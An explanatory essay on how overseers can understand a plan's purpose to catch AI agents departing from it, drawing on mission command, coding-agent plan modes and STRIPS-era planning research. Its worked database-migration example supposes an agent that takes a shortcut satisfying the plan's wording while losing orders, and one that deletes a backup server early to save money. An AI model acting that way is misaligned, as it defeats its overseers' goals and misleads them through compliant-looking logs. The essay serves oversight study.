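# Understanding a plan's purpose well enough to notice when execution departs from it

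## Why is approving a plan not enough?

Plan approval is a way of supervising work that someone else will do. One party writes out the steps, another reads and approves them, and the work then goes ahead on that basis. Building contractors and military staffs have long worked this way, and makers of AI agents now build it into their products. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands and edit files as well as write text.

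The planner writes the plan. The overseer, a person or system, approves it and is responsible for noticing when execution departs from it. The executor, a person or AI agent, carries it out. One party can hold two of these roles, and in current coding agents the same model often plans and executes.

Approving a plan allows the executor to start work, but it doesn't ensure that the executor will do what the overseer wanted, because written steps leave a good deal open and circumstances can change after approval. Armies have long addressed this problem with commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state.

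Consider a company that wants to move its customer database to a new server overnight without losing a record. An AI agent proposes seven steps, and the engineer on duty approves them:

1. Back up the database.
2. Test-restore the backup: load it onto a spare machine and see that it works.
3. Stop new writes, so that nobody can add or change a record.
4. Copy the data to the new server.
5. Compare the old database with the new one.
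6. Switch traffic to the new server.
7. Keep the old server for seven days.

The letter of the plan is the steps, order and limits as written. The purpose of a step is the condition it should bring about or protect, together with the later step or final goal that needs that condition. Planning researchers call a record of this dependency a causal link. Step 3 keeps the data from changing while the agent copies and compares it. Step 7 preserves a way back, so if a fault in the new database comes to light on Thursday, the original still exists. An engineer can approve step 7 without having thought of this purpose.

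### Splitting the roles

The engineer Eric Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, makes a general case for keeping these roles apart. In an open agency, people give a goal as a prompt to several generative models, which produce competing plans. Critics, some of them AI systems, help compare the plans and choose one. Other agents carry it out in small increments within a budget and a schedule, and independent monitors report results that guide revisions. Drexler contrasts this with an older picture of advanced AI as a single agent that forms goals and plans in private, so that people may see only what it does. In his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, humans with AI advisers choose among the plans. The separation is only between roles, and Drexler stresses that one very capable model could in principle fill any or all of them.

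Plans appeal to overseers because they exist outside the system that made them. Drexler argues that the components that execute a plan must be able to interpret it as actions, that people may also be able to read it (with caveats), and that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. But being interpretable as actions is a modest standard, because an executor could keep the old server for exactly seven days with no information about why.

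A reader commenting on *The Open Agency Model* argues that choosing among plans conveys little about what the evaluators prefer. A proposal for an advanced task takes up at least kilobytes. Even if the evaluators could read four billion proposals, far more than is realistic, picking one would convey only log₂(4 × 10⁹), or about 32 bits, of information about their preferences. That is four bytes, while the plan contains thousands of bytes of detail. The commenter would put more weight on repeated feedback. By the same arithmetic, the engineer's yes or no to the database plan conveys at most one bit.

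Overseers can stop a bad plan by rejecting it, and they also express their preferences when they write the goal or edit a draft. But an executor cannot work out from the approval alone what the overseer cared about in each step.

Another commenter objects that any AI system, unitary or not, could write a deceptive plan, and would want engineers to examine the system's internal activations from when it wrote the plan. Drexler relies instead on independent monitoring, so even in the open agency model, approval is only one safeguard among several. The model does not specify how much the monitors must understand about a plan to monitor it well.

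### Plan approval in coding agents

Programmers already work with a small version of this arrangement. When a user switches Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into plan mode, the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan. In most sessions, the program blocks edits to the source code until the user approves the plan. The user's main choices are to ask for more planning, to approve the plan and review each edit by hand, or to approve it and let the agent proceed in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. The classifier blocks actions that go beyond the request, target unrecognized infrastructure or seem to result from hostile text the agent has read.

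Auto mode would give an engineer some protection if the agent tried to access other systems during the database move. Judging whether the agent's comparison in step 5 was thorough enough to reveal a missing record is a different task, which requires knowing why the step is there.

Other companies use much the same design. The agent in xAI's *Plan Mode* can start planning on its own when a task looks ambiguous. Google (2025) lets users of its Antigravity platform comment on an implementation plan as they would on a shared document, and the agent incorporates the comments without stopping work. In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the user edits the plan and clicks to build it. Cursor's *Plan Mode* guide acknowledges that the agent sometimes builds something other than what the user wanted, and advises users to revert the changes, make the plan more specific and run it again. This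 is sensible advice for code, but it works only if the user has noticed the mismatch and can still revert the changes.

Some of these tools record the purpose of the whole task. OpenAI's *Best practices* for its Codex agent tells users to state a goal, the context, the constraints and what should be true when the work is done. Codex also has a planning command and a separate command that keeps a goal attached to the session while the agent works (*Slash commands in Codex CLI*). The planner in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) writes plans with seven sections, including the goal, the verification criteria and the risks. Neither format has a place for the purpose of each step.

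The plans that developers keep are organized in a similar way. For *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) searched 36,710 software repositories and found 85 plan files in ten of them. Of these files, 54 had implementation steps, 46 listed the files and locations to change, and 40 covered testing and validation. The researchers put goals and scope in a general overview category, and they found sections on design constraints and decisions in 21 files. No category covered the reasons for individual steps. The evidence is thin because 66 of the 85 files came from one repository. The researchers also categorized whole sections, so their counts would miss a reason given in half a sentence. Still, they recommend the three most common categories as the minimum for a plan file, and the database plan could meet that minimum without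 explaining why the old server stays.

Reading the plan carefully helps less than one might hope. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments, with varying degrees of involvement in planning and execution. Being involved helped them repair imperfect plans and fix errors during execution, but it did not lead them to trust the agent when it was right and doubt it when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that plausible plans misled the participants. Agents have improved a great deal since the experiment, so its agent's error rate means little today. But better-written plans would probably not make a plausible mistake easier to spot.

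A more detailed plan only partly solves this problem. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reported that under-specified plans led agents to misinterpret goals and overlook constraints, which is one reason to put effort into planning. But they also reported that they could not always tell in advance how much guidance an agent would need, or when giving it would take more effort than the agent saved. Even a detailed plan may guide an agent less as the work goes on. A developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) called agents "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time".

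### Keeping the letter and serving the purpose

An overseer can check whether any execution followed the plan as written and whether it served the plan's purpose. An execution can do both, just one of these, or neither, and the database move can end in any of the four resulting cases.

If all goes well, the agent follows the plan as written and achieves its purpose. It backs up the database at ten in the evening, loads the backup onto a spare machine and confirms that it is sound. It stops writes at half past midnight, copies the data from the old server, compares the two databases, switches traffic at four and leaves the old server untouched for a week.

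On another night the agent takes a shortcut that the plan's wording allows. For step 4 it loads the ten o'clock backup onto the new server because that is quicker than copying from the old one. For step 5 it compares the lists of tables on the two servers, and they match. But customers kept placing orders until half past midnight, and none of the orders placed after the backup reached the new server. Nobody notices during the week. On the eighth day the agent removes the old server, as the plan permits, and deletes the only copy of those orders. The log lists seven steps in the right order. This is letter-compliant defeat, meaning execution that satisfies the plan as written but defeats its purpose.

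The third execution runs like the first until the third day after the move, when the old server reports a failing disk. The agent has permission to use the company's spare machines. It copies the old server's entire contents onto one of them, checks the copy and shuts the old server down. This breaks step 7 but serves its purpose, because the company has an intact copy of the old server to fall back on for the remaining four days.

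In the fourth, the agent deletes the old server on the second day to save the rental fee. On the fifth day, staff discover that the copying garbled some customer records, which the comparison missed. They can repair the older records from the backup, but not those that customers created after ten o'clock, because the only intact originals were on the old server.

An overseer who simply compares actions with the written steps will reach these verdicts:

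| | Purpose served | Purpose defeated |
|---|---|---|
| **Letter kept** | Passes the execution, correctly | Passes the execution, wrongly |
| **Letter broken** | Flags the execution, wrongly | Flags the execution, correctly |

The comparison is attractive because a program can do much of it at scale. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed plan compliance in 21,120 recorded runs of programming agents. But the comparison misjudges two of the four cases. If the engineer had tightened step 5 to "compare every record", it would have caught the missing orders. It still would not distinguish the third execution from the fourth, because the old server disappears early in both.

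A wrong flag may do little harm if the overseer can look into it and let the agent continue, but to do that the overseer has to know what the old server was for. The overseer also gets no flag to look into on the night the orders are lost.

Waiting for the outcome is not a safe substitute either. If the copying had been flawless, the agent that deleted the old server on the second day would have lost nothing. But the company would still have had no way to revert for the rest of the week, and step 7 was meant to provide one whether or not anybody needed it.

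The copy to the spare machine was justified replanning, which is a change to the steps that responds to a real change in circumstances, still serves the approved purpose and stays within the executor's authority. Without permission to use spare machines, the agent would have served the purpose but overstepped its role. The early deletion was drift, which is a departure from the approved purpose that no change in circumstances justifies. An executor can also fail through missed replanning, which means continuing with a step after the assumption that justified it has failed. If the agent had received the disk warning and left the old server running until it died, the company would have lost its ability to roll back, while the log would still have listed step 7 as in progress.

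Developers who supervise coding agents worry about purpose at least as much as about forbidden acts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they intervene. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changes beyond the request (51%). Only about a third mentioned risky commands or files that the agent should not touch. Developers who had stepped in over unrequested changes were more likely to want the agent to check in when it departed from the original plan (59%, compared with 34% of the others).

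Such a check-in would have alerted the engineer both times the old server was removed early. It would not have come on the night the orders were lost, because the agent followed the plan. The record of the agent's actions that night did show that it had copied from the ten o'clock backup. But only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said that they log or audit what their agents do.

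## What does mission command require people to know about a plan?

Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves most of the method to them. The U.S. Army's current manual, *Mission Command* (2019), begins its history of the approach with Prussian officers who reformed their army after Napoleon defeated it at Jena. They had realized that a commander in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and would respond sooner if he had the authority to decide. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought that no plan held with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the main enemy force. He wanted orders to name the objective and the missions, and to leave tactics to the officers on the spot. An American regulation of 1905 applied the same reasoning to orders that took time to arrive.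 If the situation could change in the meantime, the sender was to stress the object and leave the means open.

An AI agent copying a database also sees things before the engineer does. But someone with this much freedom has to know more about a plan than someone who only carries out its steps, and armies have put a good deal of work into specifying what that person needs to know.

### The parts of an intent statement

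The U.S. Army wants a commander's intent to let subordinates achieve the desired results without further orders, even when the operation does not go as planned. Commanders choose their own format, but an intent statement may contain a purpose, key tasks and an end state.

The purpose explains how the unit's operation supports what the higher commander is trying to do. It should not repeat the reason given in the unit's own mission. Suppose a company's mission is to take a bridge so that its battalion can cross a river. The purpose might add that the division needs troops on the far bank by dawn to cut off a retreating enemy. If the enemy blows up the bridge, a captain who knows the purpose will start looking for a ford.

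Key tasks are the significant things the force as a whole must do to reach the end state, such as controlling a piece of ground. Commanders don't assign them to particular units in the intent. They give the purpose of each key task so that subordinates can use the tasks to keep working toward the end state when the planned approach no longer fits the situation. These purposes are the closest an intent statement comes to giving the purpose of a step, although a plan usually has many more steps than key tasks.

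The end state is the set of conditions the commander wants in place when the operation ends. It may describe the friendly force in relation to the enemy, the terrain and the civilian population.

The commander's intent should fit into a brief paragraph. Commanders write it personally and deliver it face to face if they can, so that subordinates can ask about anything unclear. Field Marshal William Slim, whom the U.S. Army quotes on this point, drafted the intention in his operation orders himself throughout the Second World War and left the rest to his staff.

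Subordinates also learn the intent of the commanders above their own. Each intent has to fit within the intent two levels up, so a company commander should know what both the battalion and the brigade are trying to achieve. The Army does this for unity of effort. Knowing the brigade's intent also gives the company commander a basis for choosing what to do next if the battalion's plan collapses and its commander is out of contact.

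### An intent statement for the database move

Suppose that the engineer's manager wants the company's shop to be ready for a holiday sale in three weeks, and that the manager's director wants customers to be able to rely on the orders they have placed. The engineer might write:

> The purpose is to put the customer database on a server that can handle the holiday sale, without putting any customer's order at risk. Keeping every record matters more than finishing tonight. The key tasks are to prevent changes to the data during copying and comparison, so that the two databases can match; to confirm that every record on the old server has reached the new one, so that no order disappears; and to keep the original data intact and usable for seven days after a successful move, so that staff can recover from faults that appear late. In the end state, customers can place orders again by six in the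 morning. Either the new server handles all traffic and holds every record unaltered, or the old server is back in service with nothing lost.

This rules out the shortcut that lost the orders, because matching lists of tables could not confirm that every record had arrived. It also rules out deleting the old server early to save the rental fee. However, a checked copy on a spare machine would serve the same purpose as the server with the failing disk.

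It settles some questions that the seven steps do not cover. If a fifth of the data still hasn't been copied at half past five, the agent should bring the old server back online and try again another night, because the sale is three weeks away. If the agent finds misspelled customer names on the old server, it should copy them as they are and report them, because the end state requires unaltered records.

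The statement leaves other decisions open, some deliberately. The agent may choose any method of comparing the records that covers all of them. The statement does not authorize the agent to use a spare machine, spend money or let other staff see customer data. The U.S. Army handles such matters separately. Its orders allocate resources and delegate authority, and commanders identify the decisions that only they may make.

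A less obvious gap concerns orders that customers place after the move. If a fault forces the company back to the old server on the third day, those orders will exist only on the new server. Neither the intent statement nor step 7 specifies whether "recover" includes them, and the engineer may never have considered the question.

### When a subordinate may depart from the order

The U.S. Army uses the term disciplined initiative for the duty to act within the commander's intent when the plan no longer fits. Subordinates follow their orders until they realize the orders no longer suit the situation, for example because the enemy has done something unforeseen, a more serious threat has appeared, or an opportunity offers a better chance of success than the original course. They then adjust, and report the new situation when they can. The Army requires this, so a soldier who keeps following an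 order that has stopped making sense is at fault. In an AI agent, the same failure would be missed replanning.

Before acting, a subordinate has to ask whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent, and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation. An action can further the intent and still not be worth that risk. If the agent finished its comparison at two in the morning, switching traffic immediately would serve the purpose of the move. But if another team planned to connect the payment system to the new server at four, then for two hours customers could order but not pay.

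Before departing from an order, a subordinate who has time should describe the situation to the commander and recommend a course of action, so that the commander can adjust what other units are doing. A subordinate who cannot reach the commander, or who would lose a fleeting opportunity by waiting, must depart from the order without asking. A subordinate who is unsure whether to ask or act should act, as long as the action stays within the commander's intent. As a middle course, subordinates can report what they intend to do and go ahead unless the commander forbids it.

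The Army illustrates this with the invasion of Sicily in July 1943. Some 3,400 American paratroopers were supposed to form a buffer ahead of an amphibious landing, but winds of up to 40 knots scattered them far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked nearby enemy positions, cut communications lines and set up roadblocks. The most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure. The paratroopers could no longer follow the plan for where to land and assemble, but they still kept the defenders occupied. However, the Army chose this example because it ended well, and it doesn't show how often scattered troops misjudge what their commander would want.

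The rule about acting when in doubt does not transfer well to AI agents. It makes sense for soldiers who have lost radio contact or see an opportunity that will soon pass. An agent moving a database can usually message the engineer. It might have to act before getting a reply if a disk is failing, but it can wait if the only concern is a rental fee.

### What briefs and rehearsals reveal

Commanders cannot assume that people have understood a mission just because it was stated clearly. *I Don't Know What I've Said* (Crissman, 2022) describes commander's intent, the confirmation brief and the backbrief as linked techniques for delivering a mission and checking that its recipients understood it. Crissman, a retired major general, takes the title from the saying "I don't know what I've said until you tell me what you've heard."

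Subordinate leaders give a confirmation brief immediately after they receive an order. They state the commander's intent, their own task and its purpose, and how their mission relates to those of other units. The commander can then correct any misunderstanding before anyone builds a plan on it. According to an officer in *8-23 Brief Purpose*, a Marine Corps University training page, the brief also helps the senior commander and staff find gaps in their own plan.

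The backbrief comes later, when subordinates have worked out how they will carry out the mission and explain their plan to the commander. It can show that someone who repeats the intent correctly has made a plan that would defeat it. In a confirmation brief, the agent moving the database might well have answered that no order could be lost. In a backbrief, it would have had to explain that it planned to load the ten o'clock backup, and the engineer could have asked what would happen to orders placed after ten.

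A rehearsal can bring out conflicts between plans that each look sound alone. The U.S. Army's *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose* describes a combined arms rehearsal, in which commanders, intelligence officers, artillery planners and platoon leaders gather around a terrain model or large map and act out the plan. Had the engineer talked through the night's plan with the payments team in this way, they would probably have noticed what an early switch would do to payments. Rehearsals take time, but Army observers complained in the 1990s that units relied on backbriefs even when they had time for something more thorough.

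In an 1864 letter, Ulysses Grant asked William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see a plan. Six days later Sherman sent one, writing that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or against Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. Grant could see from this reply that Sherman understood what the campaign had to do for the other Union armies. The reply also meant that Grant could watch for Confederate troops leaving Johnston's army to fight elsewhere, whatever route Sherman took.

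Even a good brief shows only how someone expects to act in the situations it covers. The researcher Lawrence Shattuck ran an experiment with battalion and company commanders to see whether subordinates would make the choices their commander wanted.

### Watching the execution

Commanders remain responsible for the decisions they delegate. The U.S. Army expects commanders to check on subordinates during an operation and redirect them where necessary, and it gives commanders staffs to help.

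Much of this work starts during planning. Staffs mark decision points, the times or places where they expect the commander to have to make a choice. Commander's critical information requirements are the facts the commander has asked for to make those choices in time. Staffs also try to predict variances, which are differences between the actual situation and the one assumed in the order, and to identify what the commander could do about each.

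Once the operation begins, as The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)* explains, staff members monitor conditions and ask whether a change amounts to a variance, especially one that brings an opportunity, threat or risk. If it does, the operations staff quickly compare the current situation with the expected one to establish what decision the commander faces. They then develop a course of action. For the database move, the engineer could prepare a short list of decision points:

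| Decision point | What the engineer needs to know | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent stops writes | Did the backup load and work on the spare machine? | Go ahead, make a new backup, or postpone |
| Before the agent switches traffic | Does the comparison cover every record, and do they all match? | Switch, copy again, or return to the old server |
| Before the agent removes the old server | Has anyone reported a fault that staff have not yet repaired? | Remove it or keep it longer |

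Each row depends on knowing what a step is for. An engineer who thinks of step 5 as a formality will ask only whether the agent has done the comparison.

A variance is a change in the situation, and a deviation is a change in what the executor does. The failing disk was a variance, and copying the old server to a spare machine was a deviation in response to it. Deleting the server to save money was a deviation that didn't respond to any variance. An overseer who can see both the situation and the agent's actions can usefully ask which variance each deviation responds to.

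But on the night the agent lost the orders, the engineer had no variance or deviation to see. The engineer could have caught the error only by measuring progress toward the end state, for example by counting the orders on each server. Army staffs do something similar with running estimates, which Small Wars Journal describes as ongoing assessments of progress toward an end state.

These assessments go out of date. Army training observers quoted in Small Wars Journal found that division staffs often brought inaccurate information to decision meetings because the battle had moved on. The British general J. F. C. Fuller warned that headquarters that lose touch with the front end up fighting "a mythical headquarters battle". An engineer reading hourly summaries could have the same problem, because an agent may finish one step and be well into the next before the summary arrives.

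### Three objections

Intent statements are often vague. A commander can define success so loosely that almost any result fits, and then regard the lack of detail as trust in subordinates. The Australian Army Research Centre quotes Rupert Hoskin, then a lieutenant colonel, who in 2011 called this "simplistic and lazy". In Hoskin's account, the subordinate starts with poor guidance and works hard until the results stray from an intent the commander thought through only later. By then a light correction is not enough, and the commander has to intervene.

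Commanders are usually advised to write better orders, which is fair, but they are poor judges of their own clarity because they already know what they meant. The U.S. Army's Special Warfare Center and School wants superiors who are tempted to intervene to first ask themselves whether the order was clear, the end state precise and the acceptable risks explicit. A confirmation brief is a better test because someone else has to interpret the order.

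Another objection is that tightly coordinated operations need detailed orders. The U.S. Army largely accepts this. River crossings and air assaults require many units to act together within a short time, so the Army controls them more centrally than pursuits. The level of detail can also vary within an operation. An air assault's flight and landing require precise synchronization, but its ground maneuver plan needs less detail.

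The database plan divides in the same way. Steps 3 to 6 must happen in order, because a copy made before the agent stops writes can miss new orders, and a comparison made after the switch comes too late to prevent trouble. The engineer could require that sequence and still let the agent decide how to preserve the original data for a week. Purpose still matters within the fixed sequence. Even in a highly controlled operation, the Army expects subordinates to use initiative when existing orders stop making sense. Similarly, if the copying fails halfway, the agent will need some basis for deciding whether to resume or start again.

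The best-supported objection is that armies practice mission command less than they preach it. General Stephen Townsend, then head of the U.S. Army's training command, admitted in remarks published by Joint Base Langley-Eustis that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". Practice depends heavily on the unit. The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) argues that differences in trust alone can produce results from excellent to inferior. Technology can make matters worse. One study summarized in Air University's *Mission Command* describes senior commanders who watch live data feeds and feel compelled to intervene when a subordinate deviates slightly from what they expected. Such intervention reduces trust and leaves subordinates less used to deciding for themselves.

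The U.S. Army responded in part by rewriting its doctrine. The 2012 edition used "mission command" to mean a philosophy, a system and a staff function, while the 2019 edition uses it only for the general approach. Clearer terms may reduce the confusion, but they will not stop a general with a live video feed from interfering. An engineer watching an agent's actions live could easily interfere too, for example by stopping the agent from making a sensible copy on a spare machine because the plan didn't include it.

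These failures show that stating a purpose does not ensure that people will act on it, but they don't show that knowing the purpose is useless. The case for mission command rests mostly on military history and professional experience, which are weaker evidence than controlled comparisons would be.

### Who has to learn the purpose?

In mission command, commanders pass knowledge of the purpose down to the people who carry out the plan. Writing about military AI tends to describe knowledge passing in the same direction. A War on the Rocks article, for instance, recommends that the Army record how its leaders make decisions, partly to refine its algorithms and make mission command possible in teams of humans and machines.

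When an AI agent writes the plan, some of the knowledge has to pass from the agent to the person overseeing it. The engineer knows why the company is moving its database. But the agent proposed the test restore and the seven-day wait, and the engineer may have approved them without knowing what they protect. On individual steps, the engineer is in the position of a subordinate who has just received an order.

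Grant also had to understand someone else's plan, but he had commanded armies himself and could supply many of the reasons that Sherman left out of his letter. The U.S. Army relies on the same kind of background when it counts common doctrine and professional education as the start of shared understanding. An engineer who has moved twenty databases can similarly supply many of the reasons behind the seven steps, while one who has never moved a database may follow every sentence and still not see why the old server has to stay.

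The agent and the engineer would then have to brief each other. The agent explains how it will carry out each step and what the step protects, as in a backbrief. The engineer then says what each step is for, as in a confirmation brief, and the agent or a more experienced colleague listens for mistakes. An engineer who says step 7 is meant to keep spare hardware available has misunderstood it, and might let the agent wipe the old server as long as the machine stayed in the rack.

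The engineer remains in command. The agent's reason for a step is part of the proposal, and the engineer can reject it. The agent may have written "seven days" because that is the usual period in similar plans. If the company's accountants check the order records only once a month, a week is too short to catch the faults they would find, and the engineer should change the number. So learning the purpose of a step includes checking it against aims the engineer knows better than the agent does.

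It also matters who writes the intent statement. If the agent drafts both the statement and the steps, a match between them shows only that the agent has been consistent, and the engineer can approve both as casually as the plan alone. Slim's habit was to draft that one paragraph himself, and an engineer who did the same would gain a safeguard for little effort. An engineer who had not understood the steps could still write the purpose and the end state from knowledge of the business, but would find it harder to write the key tasks with a reason for each.

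## What does it mean to know what a step is for?

An engineer who approves the seven steps without knowing why the old server has to stay lacks a specific kind of knowledge. Researchers in AI planning, who write programs that work out sequences of actions, had to define that knowledge precisely in the early 1970s, because a robot has no experience to help it fill in the reasons a plan leaves out.

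Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, pushed boxes between rooms. One program, STRIPS, wrote its plans, and another, PLANEX, supervised their execution. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) explains that PLANEX had to keep checking whether the steps so far had produced the expected results, which steps remained, and whether the robot could carry them out from its current situation. A list of steps alone doesn't contain this information, so the researchers stored each plan in a form that distinguished the effects the plan needed from side effects and showed why it needed them.

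### Preconditions, effects and causal links

In STRIPS, each action is described by its preconditions and effects. The preconditions must be true before the robot can act. The effects are the facts that the action makes true (its add list) and false (its delete list). To push a box through a door, the robot must be in the same room as the box, and the door must lead out of that room. Afterwards, the robot and the box are in the next room and no longer in the first. STRIPS assumes that everything else stays the same.

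A causal link joins two such descriptions. It consists of a step that produces a condition, the condition itself, and a later step that needs it. The condition has to stay true between the two steps, so a planner must not put any step that would destroy it between them. In the database plan, switching traffic lets customers place orders again, which would destroy the condition that the comparison needs, so the switch has to come after the comparison.

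The database plan has these links, if the starting situation and the final goal count as steps:

| Condition | Produced by | Needed by |
|---|---|---|
| The original data is intact | Starting situation | Steps 1, 4, 5 and 7 |
| The new server is running and has room | Starting situation | Steps 4 and 6 |
| A backup exists | Step 1 | Step 2 |
| The agent knows that the backup works | Step 2 | Step 4 |
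| Nobody can change the data | Step 3 | Steps 4, 5 and 6 |
| The new server holds every record | Step 4 | Step 5 and the goal |
| The agent knows that the databases match | Step 5 | Step 6 |
| Customers' traffic goes to the new server | Step 6 | The goal |
| The original data has stayed usable for seven days | Step 7 | The goal |

Some of these links are the engineer's choices. A copying command runs without a backup, and a server can receive traffic even if nobody has checked it. Steps 2 and 5 produce only knowledge and change nothing on either server. They are linked to steps 4 and 6 because the engineer isn't willing to copy without a tested backup or to switch without a confirmed match. If the engineer recorded only what the commands require, steps 1, 2 and 5 would seem to serve no purpose, and a program that removes unnecessary steps would remove them.

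### Working backwards from the goal

The kernel at a given point in a plan is the set of conditions that must hold there for the rest of the plan to succeed. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, gives a rule for computing it from the end of the plan. The kernel after the last step is the goal. The kernel before any step consists of the step's own preconditions, plus whatever the next kernel contains that the step does not produce:

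Kᵢ = Pᵢ ∪ (Kᵢ₊₁ \ Aᵢ)

Here Kᵢ is the kernel before step i, Pᵢ is the set of preconditions of step i, and Aᵢ is the set of conditions the step adds.

For the database move, the goal has three parts: the new server holds every record, traffic goes there, and the original data has stayed usable for seven days. Step 7 produces the last of these and needs the original data to be intact, so in the kernel before step 7 one replaces the other. Repeating this for each step gives:

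| Point in the plan | Kernel |
|---|---|
| Before step 7 | Every record is on the new server; traffic goes there; the original data is intact |
| Before step 6 | Every record is on the new server; the agent knows that the databases match; nobody can change the data; the new server is running and has room; the original data is intact |
| Before step 5 | Every record is on the new server; nobody can change the data; the new server is running and has room; the original data is intact |
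| Before step 4 | The agent knows that the backup works; nobody can change the data; the new server is running and has room; the original data is intact |

The tested backup is in the kernel before step 4 but not before step 6. By step 6, the agent could therefore delete it without endangering anything the plan counts as necessary. Most people would not notice from reading the seven steps that the plan allows this. An engineer who wants to keep the backup until the end of the week has to add that requirement to the goal.

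A quicker way to find a kernel is to look for every condition that an earlier step (or the starting situation) has produced and that the current step or a later one needs. Fikes and colleagues laid out their plans in a grid, the triangle table, to make this easy. Each step has a column listing what it adds and how much of that survives later steps, and a row in which the planner marks the conditions the step needs. A column at the far left holds conditions from the starting situation, and the bottom row holds the goal. The kernel before a step consists of the marked conditions in the rectangle that runs from that step's row down to the bottom row and from the left edge up to the step's own column.

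After every action, PLANEX works backward from the goal to find the latest kernel whose conditions are all true. If the goal holds, the robot stops. If an earlier kernel holds, the robot takes the step that follows it, and if none holds, PLANEX calls STRIPS to make a new plan. The robot therefore skips steps whose results already exist and repeats steps that failed. Fikes traces an imagined job in which Shakey has to push three boxes together using a partly wrong map. Shakey bumps into a box missing from the map, adds it and tries the same step again. It finds two of the boxes already side by side and omits the push that would have joined them. When a door turns out to be closed, STRIPS plans a detour, and the robot then resumes the original plan at its last step. Fikes and colleagues also describe a real experiment in which Shakey found a box blocking a doorway and reached its target through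 a different room.

They also imagine a robot that has to push a box under a window so that it can climb up and close it. When the robot arrives, it finds another box already there. Any box under the window will do, so the robot can carry on. The same is true of the copy of the old server on a spare machine, because the condition in the table is that the original data is intact, and a checked copy satisfies that. If the engineer had written "the old server is running", PLANEX's method would have found the condition false and treated a sensible repair as a failure.

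### What happens if the agent skips step 3?

Suppose the agent goes straight from testing the backup to copying. No command returns an error, but three later steps need the data not to change, and each can go wrong. An order placed at ten past one may go into a table that the agent copied at one o'clock, so the copy is incomplete. The comparison may catch this, but if the agent copies everything again while the shop is open, more orders will arrive during the copying. And even if the databases match at twenty to four, an order that comes in at ten to four will be only on the old server when the agent switches traffic at four.

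A PLANEX-style check before step 4 would have found that step's kernel false. The latest true kernel would have been the one before step 3, so the program would have gone back to step 3 and stopped the writes.

Skipping step 3 can also be harmless, for example when the payments team has closed the shop for its own maintenance and nobody can change the data. But the shop has to stay closed until the switch. If the payments team reopens it at two, the condition fails halfway through the move, even though the agent has done nothing. Knowing what a step is for therefore includes knowing how long its effect has to last. Planners can record these intervals, and Reece and Tate built an execution agent that watches for violations of them.

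A kernel check is only as reliable as the evidence for each condition. On the night the agent loaded the ten o'clock backup onto the new server, the kernel before step 5 was false because the later orders were missing. A monitor that accepted "copy complete" in the log as proof would have marked it true. STRIPS describes only an action's expected effects, so Shakey had a camera and touch sensors to correct its model of the world. The equivalent here would be to count the orders on both servers.

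### Three kinds of rationale

Causal links record only some of the reasons behind a plan. In *Rationale in Planning*, Polyak and Tate divide these reasons into causal, dependency and decision rationale.

A plan's causal rationale, covered in the previous pages, is what each step brings about and which other steps rely on it. It helps a planner find a working plan and an executor see when a plan has stopped working. For example, the execution monitor in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) uses a plan's recorded rationale to find problems and possible repairs.

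Dependency rationale records which parts of a plan depend on which decisions, so that a planner who reverses a decision knows what else has to change. Polyak and Tate illustrate it with an early system by Hayes, in which a robot has a plan for pushing two boxes together and discovers that a door on its route is locked. Hayes's program traces the failed step to the decision to use that door, discards the steps that depended on it, and keeps the rest. Simpler planners would return to the bad decision and discard everything they had worked out after it. In the database plan, steps 3 and 4 both depend on a decision to close the shop and make one copy. If the engineer decides to keep the shop open and use replication, in which the old server sends each change to the new one as it happens, those steps have to change, but the tested backup and the week of waiting can stay.

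Decision rationale is the case for choosing one option over others. Polyak and Tate borrow a format for it from design research. People record the questions they faced, the options for each, and the criteria that counted for or against each option. The engineer's question might have been how to keep the data consistent. Closing the shop is simple but loses a few hours of night-time sales. Replication loses no sales, but it takes longer to set up, and nobody on the team has done it with this database. An overseer who knows only the causal rationale understands why the data must not change, but not why the company is willing to close its shop to prevent changes.

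When Polyak and Tate wrote, planning researchers had given decision rationale the least attention of the three. People planning together seem to rely on it a good deal. In one study Polyak and Tate summarize, pairs of people making plans over a microphone discussed goals, relevant facts, and problems with each other's proposals, and none simply passed on a list of actions.

### Watching the reasons

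The reasons for a plan should be monitored if they can change. *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Veloso, Pollack and Cox, 1998) addresses plans that take hours or days to make, such as those for a large military operation. The world may well change in that time. Because no system can monitor everything, the one in the paper monitors only the facts that influenced its decisions. Each rationale-based monitor keeps checking one such fact and fires when it changes.

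Their system has three types of monitor. A subgoal monitor checks a precondition the planner could bring about with further steps. A usability-condition monitor checks something outside the planner's control, such as the weather where a helicopter has to land. A quantified-condition monitor tracks which items belong to a group, such as the packages in Pittsburgh that have to go onto a truck.

When a monitor fires, the planner can add steps to the plan, cut steps, or jump to an option it had considered earlier. If another package arrives in Pittsburgh, the planner adds the task of loading it. If the plan is to make a river impassable by destroying every bridge, and one bridge becomes unusable for some other reason, the planner cuts the steps for destroying it. If fog closes in on the landing site, no extra step will help, and the planner has to jump to an earlier option.

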